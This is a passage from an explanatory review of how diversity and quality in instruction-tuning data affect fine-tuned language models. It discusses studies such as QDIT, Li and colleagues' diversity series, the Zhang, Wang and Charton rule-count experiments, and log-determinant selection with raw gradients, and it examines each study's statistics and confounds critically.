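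For each strategy they built a series of datasets, usually seven, from the least diverse the strategy could produce (0%) to the most diverse (100%). They did this for dataset sizes of 10,000, 20,000 and 30,000 examples and fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on each dataset. A judge compared the model's answers to the AlpacaEval and Arena-Hard prompts with those of a model trained on 10,000 random examples. A score of 50 means the two models did equally well.

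The researchers fitted a straight line to each series. Its slope is the change in score per percentage point of diversity, so multiplying by 100 gives the change from the least to the most diverse dataset. For prompt topics at 10,000 examples, the slope of 0.0237 means a gain of 2.4 points.

| Examples | Prompts: topic | Prompts: tag | Prompts: token | Responses: topic | Responses: tag | Responses: token |
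|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10,000 | +2.4 | +4.9 | −5.5 | +0.7 | +3.6 | +5.4 |
| 20,000 | +1.7 | +3.8 | −2.8 | +1.0 | +1.7 | +6.7 |
| 30,000 | +1.5 | +2.1 | −1.8 | +0.6 | +2.0 | +10.1 |

Whether diverse prompts or diverse responses are better depends on the level at which diversity is measured. At the two coarser levels, diverse prompts mostly helped more than diverse responses. At the token level, diverse responses helped, while diverse prompts did harm.

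The topic effects are small. With about 1,300 test prompts in all, a single score near 50 has a standard error of up to about 1.4 points. All six topic effects are positive, but they are not independent because the series share a pool and a baseline.

The effects of prompt diversity also shrink as the datasets grow, but this may reflect the 0% to 100% scale more than diversity itself. An average topic has about 58 prompts, so a dataset of 10,000 needs about 170 average topics and one of 30,000 needs over 500. The "0%" dataset is therefore less narrow at the larger size, so going from 0% to 100% is a smaller change. That makes it more striking that the response-token effect grows from 5.4 to 10.1 points.

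Li and colleagues suggest that token diversity in prompts fails because unusual words do not give a request a different meaning, and because a model may need to see the same wording repeatedly to learn what an instruction looks like. Prompts with many uncommon tokens may also be odd or unwieldy, such as long pasted documents.

The whole comparison is limited because each response stayed attached to its prompt, so choosing examples for their responses also changed which prompts the model saw. A cleaner test would keep the prompts fixed and write sets of responses to them that differ in diversity.

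### How the standard scores fared

Li and colleagues also computed seven standard scores for every dataset of 10,000 examples and correlated them with performance.

| Score | Computed on prompts | Computed on responses |
|---|---|---|
| Average length | −0.21 | 0.73 |
| Entropy of token frequencies | 0.04 | 0.58 |
| Self-BLEU | 0.42 | −0.02 |
| Compression ratio | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| Average embedding distance | 0.11 | −0.44 |
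| Ratio of distinct single tokens | −0.36 | −0.47 |
| Ratio of distinct token pairs | −0.14 | −0.41 |

With about 42 datasets (six series of seven), a correlation between about −0.30 and 0.30 is not statistically significant, and half of the correlations in the table fall in that range. Response length alone accounts for about half of the variation in performance. The correlation between response entropy and performance rose to 0.62 at 20,000 examples and 0.76 at 30,000. Models tended to do worse when the average embedding distance between their training responses was larger.

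The strongest correlation for prompts, 0.42 for Self-BLEU, is hard to interpret. Self-BLEU rises when texts overlap, so a positive correlation would normally mean that models trained on more repetitive prompts were better. Li and colleagues read it as support for diverse prompts, which makes sense only if they reversed the sign. In their appendix, they mark other reversed statistics with a minus sign, but not Self-BLEU. If they did not reverse it, the result contradicts their reading, though it would fit their idea that models benefit from recurring wording in prompts.

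### Response length as a confound

Length directly affects many diversity scores. The earlier example, "The cat sat on the mat", had a type-token ratio of 0.83. Adding "The dog sat on the rug" introduces two new words, "dog" and "rug", but the ratio falls to 7/12, or 0.58, because common words recur as a text gets longer.

*Standardizing the Measurement of Text Diversity* (2024) shows how text length can affect diversity scores, using news articles and summaries written by six language models. One of its scores adds up the ratios of distinct to total n-grams for runs of one to four words, so the maximum is 4. Full articles scored 2.64, while their first three sentences scored 3.04. The articles are about six times as long as the extracts, which may be enough on its own to make them look less diverse. All the type-token scores were highly correlated with length, whereas Self-BLEU hardly was.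 The paper concludes that type-token scores are not meaningfully comparable between texts of different lengths. It also treats a high compression ratio as a sign of redundancy rather than diversity.

Li and colleagues found that model quality correlated negatively with the ratio of distinct to total tokens in responses, but this may be a by-product of length. Longer responses have lower ratios, and they were also associated with better models. The correlations are therefore poor evidence that a varied vocabulary is harmful.

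Other scores rise with length. *Diversity-driven Data Selection for Language Model Tuning through Sparse Autoencoder* (2025) measures diversity with a sparse autoencoder, which breaks a model's internal activity into many separate features. In the Alpaca data, the number of features a text activated had a correlation of 0.92 with its length. Zhao, Andriushchenko and colleagues had found that training on the longest responses works very well, and the paper offers the correlation as a reason, since longer responses contain more to learn. The correlation also means that the number of active features is largely a measure of length. The paper's selection method begins by sorting the examples from the longest instruction to the shortest.

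A study that ignores length could thus conclude that diversity helps or that it hurts, depending on which score it uses.

### Holding length constant

Li and colleagues' token strategy has a built-in preference for long responses. To choose examples, it gives each response d the score

$$s(d) = \sum_{t \in T_d} \frac{1}{c_t + \alpha}$$

where T_d is the set of mid-frequency tokens in the response, c_t is the number of chosen examples that already contain token t, and α is a small constant. A token that few chosen examples contain adds more to the score. But every token adds something, so a response with 40 such tokens will usually beat one with 20.

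The researchers therefore repeated the response-token series at 10,000 examples with all responses close to 500 tokens long. The relation between diversity and performance stayed the same. This is good evidence that varied tokens in responses, or something that comes with them, help for reasons other than length. Li and colleagues suggest that length may be incidental, but this result doesn't show that it is. Testing that would require varying length while holding token diversity fixed.

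*ProDS* (2025) comes closer to such a test. The method selects 5% of Alpaca to suit the kind of response preferred for a particular set of test prompts. For those prompts, GPT-4 preferred slightly shorter responses. Performance hardly changed when the researchers rebuilt the selection with the longest responses they could find, while keeping the same distribution of meanings. However, *Select2Reason* (2025) found that training on the longest reasoning traces gave better results on three expert-level benchmarks than training on middling or short ones. Length probably matters more when the extra text is reasoning that the model needs to learn.

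A statistical control can be less convincing than an experiment. *MADS* (2026) favors instructions that activate many of a model's neurons, and its selections were longer on average than those of two rival methods. In a regression that controlled for length, the neuron count still predicted which instructions the method chose, which is unsurprising because the method uses that count to choose. The regression shows that the count isn't just a proxy for length, but not that the additional information trains a better model.

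### Words instead of tokens

In another check, Li and colleagues applied the same procedure to whole words instead of tokens and found no clear positive relation between diversity and performance. This result fits poorly with their explanation that varied tokens in the responses prevent overfitting, where a model memorises its training examples instead of learning something general.

If varied vocabulary helps in general, it should still help when words are counted instead of tokens. The researchers answer that the model reads tokens, so splitting text into words breaks the match with what it receives in training. However, when they selected data with Llama-2's tokenizer (the program that splits text into tokens) and trained Llama-3-8B, which uses a very different one, they still saw improvements, though less stable ones. The frequency range may also explain the result, because there are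 far more distinct words than tokens, and a range of 10 to 500 occurrences would therefore select a different part of the vocabulary.

A score computed with the trained model's own tokens worked, but an apparently similar score did not. This resembles what Yang and colleagues found for NovelSum, which predicted results best with embeddings from the model they were training.

### The same model as writer and judge

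Llama-3.1-70B-Nemotron wrote all the training responses and also judged the trained models, so it may have favored text that resembled its own. This preference should largely cancel out in comparisons with the baseline, which was also trained on Nemotron's responses. It would matter if training on the more diverse datasets made models imitate Nemotron more closely, because the judge might then give those models higher scores.

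Li and colleagues checked the judge on 500 pairs of answers from Arena-Hard, showing it each pair in both orders. Its verdict was the opposite of GPT-4 Turbo's in 8% of cases. They also had GPT-4o and Qwen2.5-72B judge four models from the response-token series at 10,000 examples, and the upward trend held with both. At two thirds of maximum diversity, the model scored 52.8 with GPT-4o and 55.4 with Qwen, slightly better than the random baseline.

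The trend also appeared with Llama-2-70B and Llama-3-8B as base models, with the datasets' original responses, and on MMLU and LiveBench, which are scored without a language model as judge. The finding about response tokens is therefore fairly robust. Li and colleagues ran these checks only on the response-token strategy, so the results for topics and tags rest on one base model and one judge.

### A task where only the rules change

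Choosing real examples for one property also changes their other properties. *Instruction Diversity Drives Generalization To Unseen Tasks* (Zhang, Wang and Charton, 2024) avoids this by using an invented task simple enough to control completely. The model receives a rule and a string of letters, and must replace the first occurrence of one pattern with another. Given the rule aa → bac and the string caaba, the correct output is cbacba.

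The researchers trained small models from scratch, so that no knowledge from pretraining could help. Every training set had a million examples, made by applying I different rules to S strings each:

$$I \times S = 1{,}000{,}000$$

They then tested the models on 100,000 examples whose rules had not appeared in training. Models trained on fewer than 300 rules never learned to apply new ones, even with more than 3,000 examples of each rule, while models trained on 1,000 rules or more always did, even with only a handful of examples of each. The change came abruptly at around 400 rules, though the paper also gives the cut-off as 500.

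Unlike benchmark correlations, this experiment can show cause, because Zhang and colleagues set the number of rules each model saw and kept nearly everything else the same. A program generated the answers, so all were correct and none was better written than another. All input strings had the same length, and scoring needed no judge. The only other thing that changed was the number of examples per rule, which fell as the number of rules rose. That should have made learning harder, so the improvement must have come from the greater number of rules.

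The experiment does not show whether prompt or response diversity matters more, because the prompt completely determines the response in this task and a training set with more rules also has more varied outputs. It does separate the prompt's instruction from the text the instruction applies to. In a further test, Zhang and colleagues varied how many times the pattern occurred in the input string. The table shows accuracy on new rules when the test strings contained from 1 to 20 occurrences.

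| Occurrences in training strings | 200 rules | 500 rules | 1,000 rules | 2,000 rules |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.41 | 0.71 |
| 10 | 0.00 | 0.00 | 0.71 | 0.88 |
| 20 | 0.00 | 0.07 | 0.28 | 0.73 |
| 1, 5, 10, 15 and 20 | 0.00 | 0.62 | 0.94 | 0.94 |

Varied inputs made up for a shortage of rules when there were 500 rules, raising accuracy from almost zero to 0.62, but not when there were only 200. The model did better with 1,000 rules and varied inputs than with 2,000 rules and uniform inputs.

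### When counting rules fails

The number of distinct rules is a diversity score, and it was a very good predictor in the first experiment. Zhang and colleagues also showed that it can fail. They trained models on many rules, but restricted the rules to patterns of one type, such as repeated letters (aaabbbccc), repeated sequences (abcabc) or mirrored sequences (abccbaabc). These training sets would have high diversity scores because they contained many rules. The models could apply new rules with the same degree of repetition, but had zero accuracy on less restricted ones.

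Combining two of the types, repeated letters and repeated sequences, did not help, but combining all three did. In *From Symbolic Tasks to Code Generation* (2024), a longer version of the study, the combination still failed with 500 rules and reached high accuracy with 5,000. High accuracy required both many rules and several kinds of rule, and no single count measures both.

How evenly the examples were spread across rules mattered less. With 1,000 rules, accuracy dropped steeply when a few rules supplied most of the examples, because many of the others then hardly appeared. With 10,000 or more rules, an uneven distribution did little harm. An entropy score would be lower for the uneven set in both cases.

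The threshold of 400 rules has no direct equivalent for an assistant, because a pretrained model can already follow many kinds of request and user requests do not divide neatly into rules. Zhang and colleagues acknowledge that their artificial setting may leave out the effects of language and prior knowledge. But they also fine-tuned Llama-2-7B on a harder version of the task, in which the model had to replace a word and encrypt the replacement by shifting its letters along the alphabet. The model learned only to copy the sentence when no replacement applied if it was trained on few distinct rules, but it learned the whole task when trained on more.

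### From strings to code and general requests

The same researchers moved to real data in *Only-IF* (2024), again keeping dataset size fixed. They fine-tuned a code model, DeepSeek-Coder-6.7B, on 20,000 examples, which were either all programming or included some general instructions from Alpaca. Its average score on programming tests was 64.2 with no general examples, peaked at 67.1 with 2,000 and fell to 64.5 with 5,000. Most of the gain at the peak came from the HumanEval benchmark, where the basic score rose from 62.2 to 68.3. The basic score on MBPP, the other benchmark, was almost unchanged.

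They also trained Mistral-7B on UltraInteract, a collection of mathematics, code and logic problems, and replaced part of it with OpenOrca, which has a wider range of instructions. The table shows results on IFEval, which tests whether a model follows precise instructions, separately from the average on the other benchmarks.

| Training data | Overall average | IFEval | Average without IFEval |
|---|---|---|---|
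| 20,000 UltraInteract | 39.1 | 25.3 | 47.3 |
| 10,000 UltraInteract, 10,000 OpenOrca | 44.9 | 43.9 | 49.0 |
| 80,000 UltraInteract | 41.7 | 24.7 | 51.6 |

The mixed dataset produced a better model overall than four times as much of the narrow mathematics and code data. The advantage came entirely from IFEval, which tests instruction following. The model trained on the larger narrow dataset scored higher on the other benchmarks, but quadrupling the narrow data did not improve its ability to follow instructions.

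Zhang and colleagues credit this to diversity across domains, but these experiments are less controlled than the string task. OpenOrca differs from UltraInteract in source, style and range, and it includes a kind of request that IFEval tests and UltraInteract lacks. A narrow dataset made only of precise instructions might have raised the IFEval score just as much.

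## What happens when diversity and quality conflict?

Keeping only the best-rated examples tends to make a dataset less varied, and selecting for variety tends to let in weaker examples. Bukharin and colleagues studied this tradeoff with QDIT (Quality-Diversity Instruction Tuning), a data selection method that lets developers adjust the balance between quality and diversity. Models trained on data selected for both did better on average than models trained on the best-rated examples alone. The researchers also claim that diversity helps most on the hardest prompts, but this depends on how one measures performance.

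### Why the best-rated examples are often alike

A quality score rates each example separately. A rating model that gives high marks to clear explanations of photosynthesis will give them to a hundred such explanations, even though the hundredth adds little to the other ninety-nine. *LASER* (2025), which proposes another selection method, describes the result as redundancy in some domains and too few examples in others.

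Some kinds of prompt probably also get higher ratings than others. A request for travel advice leaves more room for an impressive answer than a request to label a sentence as positive or negative, which calls for a single word. When Bukharin and colleagues selected 3,000 examples from Alpaca by quality alone, the instructions contained fewer distinct verb-noun pairs than a random draw did. Selecting by facility location gave more distinct pairs than the random draw and spread them more evenly.

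Selecting for difficulty has a similar effect. Pandia, Misra and Ettinger (2026), in *Rethinking Data Selection*, tested five scores meant to find the hardest examples in three multiple-choice datasets. They sorted each dataset into clusters and measured how far the selected examples departed from its original proportions. Random selection always stayed closest to those proportions, and the resulting models were often as good as or better than those trained on examples chosen for difficulty. The further a subset departed from the original proportions, the lower the model's accuracy tended to be, with correlations from −0.71 to −0.90. Subset size may explain part of this, because the subsets ranged from 1% to 75% of the data, and a larger subset resembles the full dataset more closely and usually trains a better model.

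Selecting for diversity can also lower quality, because a search for unusual requests also picks up garbled text. Cui, Cui and colleagues (2026) added quality ratings to their coverage method in *H-MSAE* for this reason. Adding more sources to a dataset can lower its quality too. With the total fixed at 31,600 questions, *OpenThoughts* (2025) got better reasoning models from the best one or two sources than from a mixture of many.

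### How QDIT weighs one against the other

QDIT builds a dataset one example at a time. Let A be the set chosen so far, F the facility location score, and q(a) the quality score of a candidate a. The candidate's combined score is

$$f(a \mid A, \alpha) = (1-\alpha)\,\big[F(A \cup \{a\}) - F(A)\big] + \alpha\, q(a)$$

The term in brackets is the coverage gain, the amount by which adding the candidate would improve coverage of the pool. The weight α ranges from 0, where only coverage counts, to 1, where only quality does. QDIT adds the candidate with the highest combined score, recalculates the coverage gains, and repeats until the dataset is full. This is called greedy selection because each step takes the best available option regardless of how it affects later steps.

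Suppose the chosen set already has several recipes, and the three remaining candidates are another excellent recipe, a decent answer to a tax question, and a garbled fragment unlike anything in the set. The table gives their combined scores at three weights.

| Candidate | Coverage gain | Quality | α = 0.9 | α = 0.5 | α = 0.1 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recipe | 0.1 | 0.9 | **0.82** | 0.50 | 0.18 |
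| Tax answer | 0.5 | 0.6 | 0.59 | **0.55** | 0.51 |
| Garbled fragment | 0.8 | 0.1 | 0.17 | 0.45 | **0.73** |

QDIT adds the tax answer only when its weighting parameter α is between about 0.38 and 0.57. It adds another recipe when most of the weight is on quality, and the fragment when most of it is on coverage.

The quality and coverage terms are on different scales, so a weight of 0.7 on quality does not mean that quality decides 70% of each choice. The coverage gain adds up improvements across the whole pool, so its size depends on the pool. It also shrinks as more of the pool has a close match in the chosen set. With a fixed weight, quality therefore has more influence on later choices than on early ones.

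### Average performance and the hardest prompts

Bukharin and colleagues selected data from five pools: Alpaca, Dolly, UltraChat, LMSYS-Chat (a million conversations between people and chatbots) and a mixture of Alpaca, Dolly and a third instruction dataset. They took 3,000 examples from Alpaca, 1,000 from Dolly and 10,000 from each of the other three, choosing them at random, by quality alone or by QDIT. They then fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter LLaMA on each selection.

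Anthropic's Claude 2 compared each model's answers on five sets of test prompts with those of a LLaMA model trained on all of Alpaca, seeing each pair in both orders. To calculate the winning score, the researchers subtracted losses from wins, divided by the number of comparisons, and added 1. The score is 1 when wins equal losses and 2 when the tested model wins every time. The researchers also scored the answers with a reward model and classed the lowest-scoring tenth of prompts as the hardest and the highest-scoring tenth as the easiest.

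| Pool | Selection | All prompts | Hardest tenth | Easiest tenth |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| UltraChat | Random | 1.138 | 1.074 | 1.167 |
| | Quality | 1.224 | 1.175 | 1.303 |
| | QDIT | 1.226 | 1.280 | 1.293 |
| LMSYS-Chat | Random | 1.113 | 1.057 | 1.187 |
| | Quality | 1.198 | 1.052 | 1.284 |
| | QDIT | 1.224 | 1.149 | 1.343 |
| Mixture | Random | 0.899 | 0.940 | 0.896 |
| | Quality | 0.959 | 0.989 | 0.984 |
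| | QDIT | 0.987 | 0.973 | 1.044 |
| Alpaca | Random | 0.929 | 0.931 | 0.937 |
| | Quality | 0.920 | 0.873 | 0.934 |
| | QDIT | 1.026 | 0.924 | 1.056 |
| Dolly | Random | 0.640 | 0.632 | 0.645 |
| | Quality | 0.710 | 0.681 | 0.746 |
| | QDIT | 0.739 | 0.742 | 0.872 |

QDIT had the highest average in every pool, though on UltraChat it beat quality selection by only 0.002. On UltraChat's hardest tenth, however, it scored 1.280 against quality selection's 1.175, so a developer looking only at the average would have missed the benefit.

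The pattern has two exceptions, both on the hardest tenth of prompts. On the mixture, QDIT scored below quality selection (0.973 against 0.989). On Alpaca, it beat quality selection but scored slightly below random selection (0.924 against 0.931). If the hardest tenth contains about 100 prompts, each of these scores has a standard error of up to about 0.1, so neither exception is strong evidence against the pattern. The gain on UltraChat isn't conclusive either.

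Bukharin and colleagues conclude that diversity improves average and worst-case performance but has little effect on the best case. Claude's verdicts don't support the claim about the best case. Averaged over the five pools, QDIT's advantage over quality selection was 0.060 on the hardest tenth and 0.071 on the easiest. The conclusion fits the reward model's scores better. On those scores, QDIT improved the average for the hardest tenth in all five pools, while the average for the easiest tenth stayed the same or fell in three.

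Selecting for quality alone led to lower scores than random selection on DROP, a benchmark that asks questions about a passage requiring steps such as counting or arithmetic. The model trained on the best-rated UltraChat examples scored 17.0, compared with 26.2 for the random draw and 26.7 for QDIT. On Alpaca, the scores were 19.6, 26.3 and 27.0. DROP accounts for most of QDIT's advantage over quality selection on the six-benchmark average in both pools, so diversity seems to have prevented a specific failure rather than improved the model at everything.

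### One reward model for the data and the answers

Bukharin and colleagues rated the training examples in every pool except Alpaca with a reward model trained on Anthropic's helpfulness and harmlessness data. They appear to have scored the finished models' answers with the same reward model. This favors quality selection, because training a model on responses the reward model rates highly teaches it to write similar ones, whether or not people would prefer them.

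The results are consistent with such a bias. Compared with random selection, quality selection raised the average reward score by 12% to 16% in the four pools rated by the reward model, but by only 3% on Alpaca, which ChatGPT rated. However, Claude's evaluation showed no improvement from quality selection on Alpaca, so the ChatGPT ratings may simply have been less useful.

The bias makes QDIT's results more convincing because QDIT gave up some quality and still got a higher average reward score. Claude's verdicts are a more independent check, although the reward model still determined which prompts counted as hardest. The researchers repeated the Alpaca comparison on the hardest prompts with three other judge models, and QDIT improved the results with each.

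*The Best of Both Worlds* (Wu, Vu and colleagues, 2024) later found the same kind of bias with another reward model, ArmoRM. Training on the 10,000 examples ArmoRM rated highest gave the best length-corrected AlpacaEval win rate of ten selection methods on all three base models tested, but the method's average score over six benchmarks was only middling. Measuring success by AlpacaEval alone would therefore have overstated the value of selecting by quality.

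### How much weight quality needs

QDIT's good results came with most of the nominal weight on quality. The main experiments set α, the weight on quality, to 0.9 for the mixture and 0.7 for the other four pools. Values from 0.5 to 0.9 generally worked best, while 0.1 significantly reduced performance. Ignoring diversity, at α = 1, also did worse than a moderate weight.

The experiments show that some attention to coverage helps once quality is ensured, but not that more diversity is always better. Ranking by facility location score alone would have put the poor datasets at α = 0.1 above the good ones at 0.7. Bukharin and colleagues plotted performance at each weight on the same kinds of test they used in the main comparison. If they chose the weights from those plots, QDIT had an advantage over the two baselines, which have no weight to adjust.

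The researchers also tried two simpler ways to combine quality and diversity on UltraChat. One filtered out near-copies, much like DEITA, and the other sorted the pool into 100 clusters and took the same number of top-rated examples from each. Both did slightly worse than QDIT on average and often much worse on the hardest prompts. The researchers argue that filtering out near-copies may not spread the examples widely enough, and that taking equal numbers from every cluster brings in poor examples from clusters that have no good ones.

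### Closeness to the test prompts

Bukharin and colleagues suggest that diverse data works because it is more likely to include an instruction close to each test prompt. For example, one test prompt asked for help making a short video. The nearest instruction in the quality-selected data was unrelated, while QDIT's data had one about making a short video on nutrition. The model trained on QDIT's data offered useful ideas, while the model trained on the quality-selected data only repeated the requirements. In every pool, QDIT's data contained the closer instruction more often across all the test prompts.

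This is plausible, but the researchers admit that the improvement is hard to attribute directly to closeness. Counting how often each dataset has the nearest match doesn't show how much nearer it is, or whether the gains came on those prompts. A direct test would be to replace the nearest matches in QDIT's data with equally good examples from elsewhere and see whether the advantage disappears.

Closeness can't be the full explanation, because random draws also usually cover a pool well, and the random baseline did worse than QDIT in all five. But if closeness explains much of the (QDIT) advantage, a diversity score should predict performance only when the pool resembles what users will ask. Facility location rewards a close match to every example in the pool, including kinds of request that no user will make. A developer who knows the intended use could get the same benefit by selecting examples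 close to it, without making the dataset broadly diverse.

### Turning quality and diversity on and off

Changing QDIT's weight always emphasizes one goal more and the other less, so it can't isolate what each contributes. Wu and colleagues compared the separate contributions using GraphFilter, which multiplies a quality score by a diversity score. The quality score compares how predictable a response is with and without its instruction. The diversity score adds up the one-, two- and three-word phrases in the instruction that no chosen example contains yet, giving more weight to distinctive ones. An example whose instruction has no new phrases therefore scores zero, however good its response is. QDIT adds its quality and diversity scores, so it can select a good enough example that doesn't improve coverage.

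They chose 10,000 examples from a pool of 300,000 that Llama-3-70B had written, trained Llama-3-8B on them, and averaged the results on six benchmarks.

| | No diversity score | With diversity score |
|---|---|---|
| No quality score | 45.51 | 46.58 |
| With quality score | 46.78 | 47.97 |

The top-left figure is the random baseline rather than the paper's own row with both scores turned off, which exactly repeats the results of a different baseline and may be a copying error. Quality alone added 1.27 points, diversity alone added 1.07, and the two together added 2.46, close to the sum of the separate gains, so there was little sign of a conflict. One likely reason is that a single strong model wrote the whole pool, which had already been filtered, so there were few bad examples to pick when selecting for diversity. The paper gives no margins of error for these figures.

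Cui and colleagues tested a wider range of methods, selecting 50,000 examples from the 939,000 in Tulu 3 and training three sizes of Qwen3. For five of the selections, they report the average quality rating and the effective rank of the embeddings. Effective rank resembles the Vendi Score and estimates how many independent directions the examples spread over. MIG, an earlier method, combines tags with quality ratings. Cui and colleagues' own method, H-MSAE, combines quality with coverage of concepts found by a sparse autoencoder.

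| Selection | Average quality | Effective rank | Qwen3-1.7B | Qwen3-4B | Qwen3-8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Random | 3.85 | 156.1 | 43.33 | 55.54 | 57.33 |
| InsTag | 4.05 | 154.1 | 43.80 | 57.06 | 58.82 |
| DEITA | 3.78 | 150.1 | 44.10 | 55.18 | 57.72 |
| MIG | 4.60 | 149.1 | 45.32 | 57.39 | 60.63 |
| H-MSAE | 4.99 | 158.2 | 46.31 | 58.18 | 61.61 |

H-MSAE beat the random draw on both quality and diversity, so a developer doesn't always have to trade one for the other. MIG scored higher than the random draw on quality but had the lowest diversity of the five, as measured by effective rank, and it produced the second-best model at every size.

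On these figures, average quality has a Pearson correlation of 0.92 to 0.98 with performance, depending on the model, while effective rank has a correlation of only 0.15 to 0.32. Ranking the datasets by effective rank would have put MIG last and the random draw second, even though the random draw had the worst or second-worst results. However, five data points are too few for a firm conclusion, and the two best methods both used quality ratings to choose their data.

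Selecting for coverage may still have helped. Without its quality weighting, H-MSAE averaged 60.54 on the largest model, keeping about three quarters of its full gain over random selection. That gain may be inflated, because the random baseline scored only 66.7 on MMLU at this size, while every other method scored about 78. QDIT, which Cui and colleagues also retested, beat random selection by 1.7, 1.3 and 3.1 points on the three models, from smallest to largest.

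The comparison also depends on what "quality" means. The scorer that Cui and colleagues used tends to rate shorter examples higher, so they had to control for length separately. *"High-Quality" Data for Early-Stage Instruction Tuning* (Necula, Gvadzabia and Serrano, 2026) divided training examples into low, middle and high groups on various simple metrics and trained a model on each group. The response ratio, which is the fraction of an example taken up by the answer, predicted the value of the data better than common quality measures did. Some of the apparent conflict between quality and diversity may therefore come from faulty quality ratings.

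### Whether the balance depends on the data budget

Studies seem to disagree about whether diversity matters more in small datasets or large ones. Wu and colleagues found that selecting by quality alone worked best at 1,000 and 5,000 examples, while selecting by InsTag's tags alone did poorly at those sizes but did better than quality alone at larger ones. They argue that a small diverse selection is more likely to include poor examples.

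Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues (2026) report the opposite trend in *Query-based Submodular Data Selection for Efficient Instruction Tuning*. Their method, QSGS, scores each candidate by how well its gradient matches those of a few examples of a target task, then subtracts a penalty for similarity to the examples already chosen. They compared it with LESS, an earlier method that selects candidates by match alone. The table shows Llama-2-7B's accuracy on MMLU.

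| Share of 270,000 examples | Random | LESS | QSGS | QSGS's lead over LESS |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5% | 46.5 | 50.2 | 51.1 | 0.9 |
| 1% | 45.9 | 46.3 | 48.5 | 2.2 |
| 0.5% | 45.0 | 45.2 | 47.9 | 2.7 |

The penalty helped most when the dataset was smallest, because each near-copy makes up a larger share of a small dataset. QSGS also adds as many as ten synthetic examples, but the penalty alone accounts for most of the improvement at the smallest size. As with QDIT, a mild setting worked best, and the match with the target task remained the main criterion.

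The two findings are compatible because Wu and colleagues compared quality alone with diversity alone, while Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues added diversity to a quality score they were already using. A small dataset has little room for bad or repeated examples. Bukharin and colleagues, who also added diversity to a quality score, likewise found the largest gains in small datasets.

Evidence from the smallest pools is less consistent. *Rethinking Data Selection for Supervised Fine-Tuning* (2024) found that selecting for quality from Dolly did worse than random selection at 1,000 examples but better at 3,000, whereas Bukharin and colleagues found that it did better than random selection at 1,000. The two studies may have measured quality differently.

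The size and variety of the pool matter as well as the size of the selection. In *Rethinking Data Selection at Scale*, Xia, Yu and colleagues (2024) tested selection methods that don't need an outside model to rate the data. On two large collections, one with over a million examples, few of these methods clearly beat random selection. They conclude that diversity matters more than quality when data comes from many sources, although the methods designed for diversity also struggled to beat random selection. Pandia and colleagues found that selecting one example from each cluster to improve coverage beat random selection on the varied Tulu 3 mixture when the selection was small. On their three narrower datasets, this method mostly just matched random selection.

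### Whether it depends on the base model

The best balance also seems to vary between base models, with no consistent pattern. When Wu and colleagues selected 10,000 examples from the same pool for each model, selecting by quality beat selecting by InsTag's tags by 0.90 points on Mistral-7B and by 0.06 on Gemma-2-2B, but lost by 0.49 on Llama-3-8B.

QSGS's average lead over LESS was 2.2 points on Llama-2-7B, 1.5 on Mistral-7B and 0.9 on Llama-3-8B. Zhao, Kawanishi and colleagues suggest that a more capable model is less affected by a poorly composed dataset. However, they used a larger collection of training datasets for Llama-3, so the smaller lead could come from the data instead of the model.

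## When does selecting data for diversity make the model worse?

Selecting data for diversity can make a model worse when the selected examples raise the diversity score without adding useful variety. More often it makes little difference compared with random selection, because a random sample from a large pool is already varied. Clear losses to random selection are rarer than some paper titles suggest. The clearest one is in the paper that proposed log determinant distance.

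### Raw gradients and short responses

Wang and colleagues used the determinant to choose data as well as to score it. At each step, their method adds the example that most increases the determinant of the similarity table, so it prefers examples unlike those already chosen. They selected 10,000 examples each from Alpaca and UltraChat, using several representations, and trained LLaMA-7B on each selection. GPT-4 then compared the models' answers with DaVinci003's. The table gives win rates, uncorrected for length, and the models' average answer length in tokens.

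| How the 10,000 examples were selected | Alpaca: win rate | Alpaca: length | UltraChat: win rate | UltraChat: length |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 18% | 90 | 57% | 213 |
| Diverse gradients, raw | 8% | 34 | 54% | 197 |
| Diverse gradients, normalised | 26% | 104 | 58% | 217 |
| Diverse LLaMA embeddings | 21% | 92 | 53% | 204 |
| Diverse MPNet embeddings | 20% | 88 | 58% | 211 |
| Smallest gradients | 37% | 136 | 63% | 249 |
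| Longest responses | 39% | 152 | 64% | 262 |

On Alpaca, selecting examples with diverse raw gradients gave less than half the win rate of a random draw. Scaling every gradient to length one, with the same algorithm and pool, raised the win rate well above that of a random draw.

The reason is the similarity formula, exp(−γd²), where d is the distance between two gradients. Suppose two gradients of length 10 are at an angle of 60 degrees, and two gradients of length 1 are at right angles. The squared distances are 100 and 2. With γ = 0.01, the value Wang and colleagues used for raw gradients, the similarities are 0.37 and 0.98. The method would treat the second pair as near-copies, even though their directions have nothing in common. With all the gradients scaled to length 1 and γ = 1, the similarities become 0.37 and 0.14, so the second pair correctly counts as more different.

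Long gradients tend to come from short responses. The loss on a response of T tokens is an average over the tokens, so its gradient is also an average:

$$\nabla \ell = \frac{1}{T}\sum_{t=1}^{T} g_t$$

where g_t is the gradient for token t. If these gradients have similar lengths and point in unrelated directions, they partly cancel, and the average shrinks in proportion to 1/√T. A response of 4 tokens would then have a gradient five times as long as a response of 100 tokens. Real token gradients are not completely unrelated, so the true ratio is probably smaller, but the results fit this account. Choosing the examples with the smallest gradients, which should favor long responses, produced a model whose answers averaged 136 tokens. Choosing for diverse raw gradients produced one whose answers averaged 34.

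The drop in win rate from 18% to 8% may overstate the damage, since GPT-4 favors long answers. Dividing win rate by answer length, the crude correction used earlier, gives 0.24 percentage points per token for the raw-gradient model and 0.20 for the random one, so the loss disappears. But this surely overcorrects, because the raw-gradient model's 34 tokens are too few to answer many of the instructions usefully.

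Results on the other benchmarks were mixed. The raw-gradient model had a higher average than the random one (22.7 against 21.6). It scored higher on MMLU (41.3 against 32.3) but lower on BBH, a set of hard reasoning problems (26.3 against 33.4). Training on short responses might well help a model pick an answer to a multiple-choice question but hurt its ability to reason in steps. The MMLU gap could also come from an unlucky random draw, since a model trained on the whole Alpaca sample scored 41.7.

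Selecting the longest responses, with no attention to diversity, gave a much higher uncorrected win rate than any diversity method. But per token of answer, selecting by length and selecting by normalised gradients were about equal on Alpaca (0.26 and 0.25). Wang and colleagues also combined the two, with most of the weight on length. This raised the win rate from 39% to 41% on Alpaca and left it at 64% on UltraChat.

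### When the pool is already varied

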